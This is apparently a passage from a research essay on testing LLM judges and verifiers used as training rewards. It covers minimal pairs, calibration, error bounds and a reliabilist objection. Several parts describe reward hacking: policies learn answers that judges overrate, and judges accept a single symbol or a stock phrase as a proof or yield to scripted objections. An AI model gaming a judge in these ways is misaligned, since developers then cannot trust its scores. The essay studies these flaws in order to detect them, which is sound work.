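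Checking a judge against independent labels is hardest where developers most need a judge, because labels are scarcest there. An answer key works for mathematics problems with a final answer, but grading proofs takes experts, and grading open-ended writing takes careful readers. Using a stronger language model in place of these people is risky, since policies can learn to write answers that the stronger model also overrates. Each check also covers only the answers written so far, and the policy may find a new way to fool the judge before the next check.

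### Reasons the verdict depends on

This criterion combines two tests. The first is to check whether the judge's reasons are true, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does for reported faults and Sun and colleagues do for comparisons. The second is to remove or refute those reasons and see whether the verdict changes.

A tester can delete the notes that support a judge's verdict and have the judge decide again from the rest. This test works if the judge first writes notes and then derives its verdict from them, as in the procedure that Tapwal and colleagues tested.

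A tester can try to refute a judge's stated reason by changing the answer so that the reason no longer applies. If the judge rejected a proof for an error in line nine, the tester repairs line nine and resubmits the proof. If it accepted a proof because all the cases were covered, the tester deletes a case. These edits create minimal pairs that can show whether the judge responds to the feature cited in its reason.

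Arguing with a judge is a poor way to refute its reasons, because models often change their verdicts when challenged. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on borderline items in tasks such as detecting toxic text. When the researchers only repeated the request, added random characters to the prompt or swapped the order of two arguments, the models changed 2 to 9% of their verdicts. They changed 25 to 71%, depending on the model, in response to scripted objections, such as the claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. When another language model argued against the verdict over ten turns, they changed 62 to 91%.

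On tasks with known labels, when judges changed their verdicts after a scripted objection, 56 to 63% of the changes were away from the right answer. We would expect about that share if the judges had been right on 60% of these hard items and then gave in whether or not they were right. A judge that changes its verdict after an objection may therefore only be yielding to pressure.

The removal test's main weakness is that a verdict can have more than one good reason. If a proof has two fatal errors, a sound verifier will still reject it after the tester repairs one, so the tester has to repair all the reported faults together. A change in the verdict is also imperfect evidence, because an edit can influence a judge without showing what the judge originally relied on. *Opening LLM Judges* makes the same distinction for edits to a judge's activations. Tapwal and colleagues consider a direct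 test of an explanation's faithfulness infeasible, because nobody can control everything in the texts that might have affected the verdict.

### Why calibration is not enough

Calibration, the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often it is right, helps a developer decide which verdicts to send to a person for review.

Agnihotri and Kapoor argue that calibration is what rewards have been missing. Their judge reads a problem and a solution and gives a probability that the final answer is correct, without writing any reasons. It gets the question with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, and the two results are averaged. A formula with two adjustable numbers, fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then corrects the probability. The researchers used the result as the reward for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters:

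| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge, same base model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge trained the policy about as well as the answer key did, but the experiment doesn't show that calibration was the reason. The ordinary judge went through the same correction, and although its probabilities were about half as accurate on the policy's answers, the 1.3-point difference between the two policies could be chance. The correction also never changes which of two answers gets the higher score. The calibrated judge was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and that may explain its advantage.

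The judge's calibration also depended on the mix of cases. On the 1,758 hard problems, it gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. On programming problems, only 74% of the answers it had rated above 0.9 before correction were correct.

The judge that follows the closing line is a more direct example of why calibration is not enough. If it reports 85% confidence in every verdict, it is perfectly calibrated on natural cases, because it is right 85% of the time. On the minimal pairs it still reports 85% but is right half the time. Calibration compares confidence with success over a set of cases, so it can't establish that a verdict is grounded, which depends on how the judge reached it.

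Agnihotri and Kapoor know that a judge can be calibrated without being informative. They point out that a model that always reports the average rate of correct answers has a calibration error of zero, and they therefore also use the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant 50% gets 0.25. The judge that follows the closing line gets

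0.85 × 0.15² + 0.15 × 0.85² = 0.13.

So the Brier score doesn't expose it either, because the closing line really is informative on natural cases.

### What a finite test can show

Suppose a verifier makes no errors in 300 independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. So at 95% confidence, the error rate is at most about 1%. With no errors, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials without an error. Three errors in 300 trials raise the bound to about 2.6%.

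The trials have to be independent. If a tester collects ten verdicts on each of 30 proofs, and the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same proof, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound is 9.5%. Using the same test to pick the best of many judges also weakens the result. Among 20 judges that each err 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through 300 trials without an error, so the tester should run the chosen judge on a new test.

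A small test gives only a rough estimate of a judge's accuracy. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged 11 of 16 transcripts that another model had edited to break a rule. Its true accuracy on such transcripts could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 89%.

Above all, the bound applies only to the kind of case the tester sampled. Gupta and Joshi report that a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters wrongly accepted answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 81% of the time on average, compared with 15% for GPT-4o and 6% for OpenAI's o1. A sample of ordinary answers would probably contain none of these, but a policy in training might produce one by chance and learn to repeat it.

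### The objection that only accuracy matters

A critic could accept all of this and still ask why the basis for a judge's verdicts should matter if the verdicts are accurate in use. The philosophical position behind this objection is reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified to the degree that the process behind it is reliable (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023, *Learning to Live with Strange Error*). If an oncologist is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a medical AI in 990, a reliabilist should trust the AI when the two disagree, however the AI works. The critic could also cite *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, which found that judges that gave their verdict before their critique often trained the better policies.

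Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that an error count leaves out the kind of error. They use an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a man named Roger identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Such a mistake should lower our confidence in his other answers, even if he makes fewer mistakes than most people. With human experts, we can usually ignore the kind of error, because we make similar errors ourselves and know roughly what to expect.

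This reply is only partly convincing. A reliabilist can count serious errors more heavily, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs admit that a ban on strange errors might force us to replace an accurate model with a less accurate one. They also doubt that a judgment with only two outcomes can be radically wrong. A verifier has only two verdicts, so this doubt applies to it, although accepting a single symbol as a proof comes close to being radically wrong.

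A better reply is that developers can't observe a judge's accuracy in use when they choose it. They have test results from other cases and need to know whether the judge will be as accurate in use. The judge that follows the closing line will be 85% accurate only while that cue matches the correct verdict in 85% of cases, and minimal pairs reveal this dependence before the mix of cases changes. On this view, most of the criteria help predict the accuracy that the reliabilist cares about.

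The objection holds for a fixed set of answers if there are plenty of labels for a representative sample. It also holds against the criterion for reasons when nobody will read the reasons. A judge that writes no reasons, like the one Agnihotri and Kapoor built, should have to meet only the other four criteria.

### Criteria as training targets

Once developers know how others will test their judges, they can quickly train for the test, as Ospanov and colleagues show. To get more proofs like their original 48, the researchers had a language model insert errors, criticise its own work and revise it. Fine-tuning models on these proofs brought the models' grades closer to experts' grades. The new set also included problems from the same competition as the original 48, so a developer who used both sets would need to keep those problems out of the training data.

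Training a judge on a criterion can help if checking is the easiest way to pass, because the judge then learns to check. Johnson and Marasović discuss an experiment in which a reading-comprehension model learned from whole groups of contrasting questions. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 77%, and the share of pairs it got entirely right rose from 52% to 65%.

A judge trained on artificial errors might learn to recognize signs that text was altered rather than the errors themselves. For example, the model that inserts the errors may always write a slightly awkward sentence where it makes a change. Testing the judge on new pairs of correct and flawed answers from the same source wouldn't reveal this. Testers should therefore keep whole kinds of error, as well as individual items, out of the training data, and have people write some of the flawed answers.

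A judge can meet other criteria through other shortcuts. The simplest way to be stable is to always give the same verdict, and a judge trained to change its verdict when someone disputes its reasons may just become easier to persuade. The criteria are harder to exploit together, because a judge that always gives the same verdict scores zero on minimal pairs, and one that detects inserted errors may miss the errors a policy makes by itself. Accuracy during training is the hardest criterion to prepare for, because the answers the judge must assess don't exist until the policy writes them.
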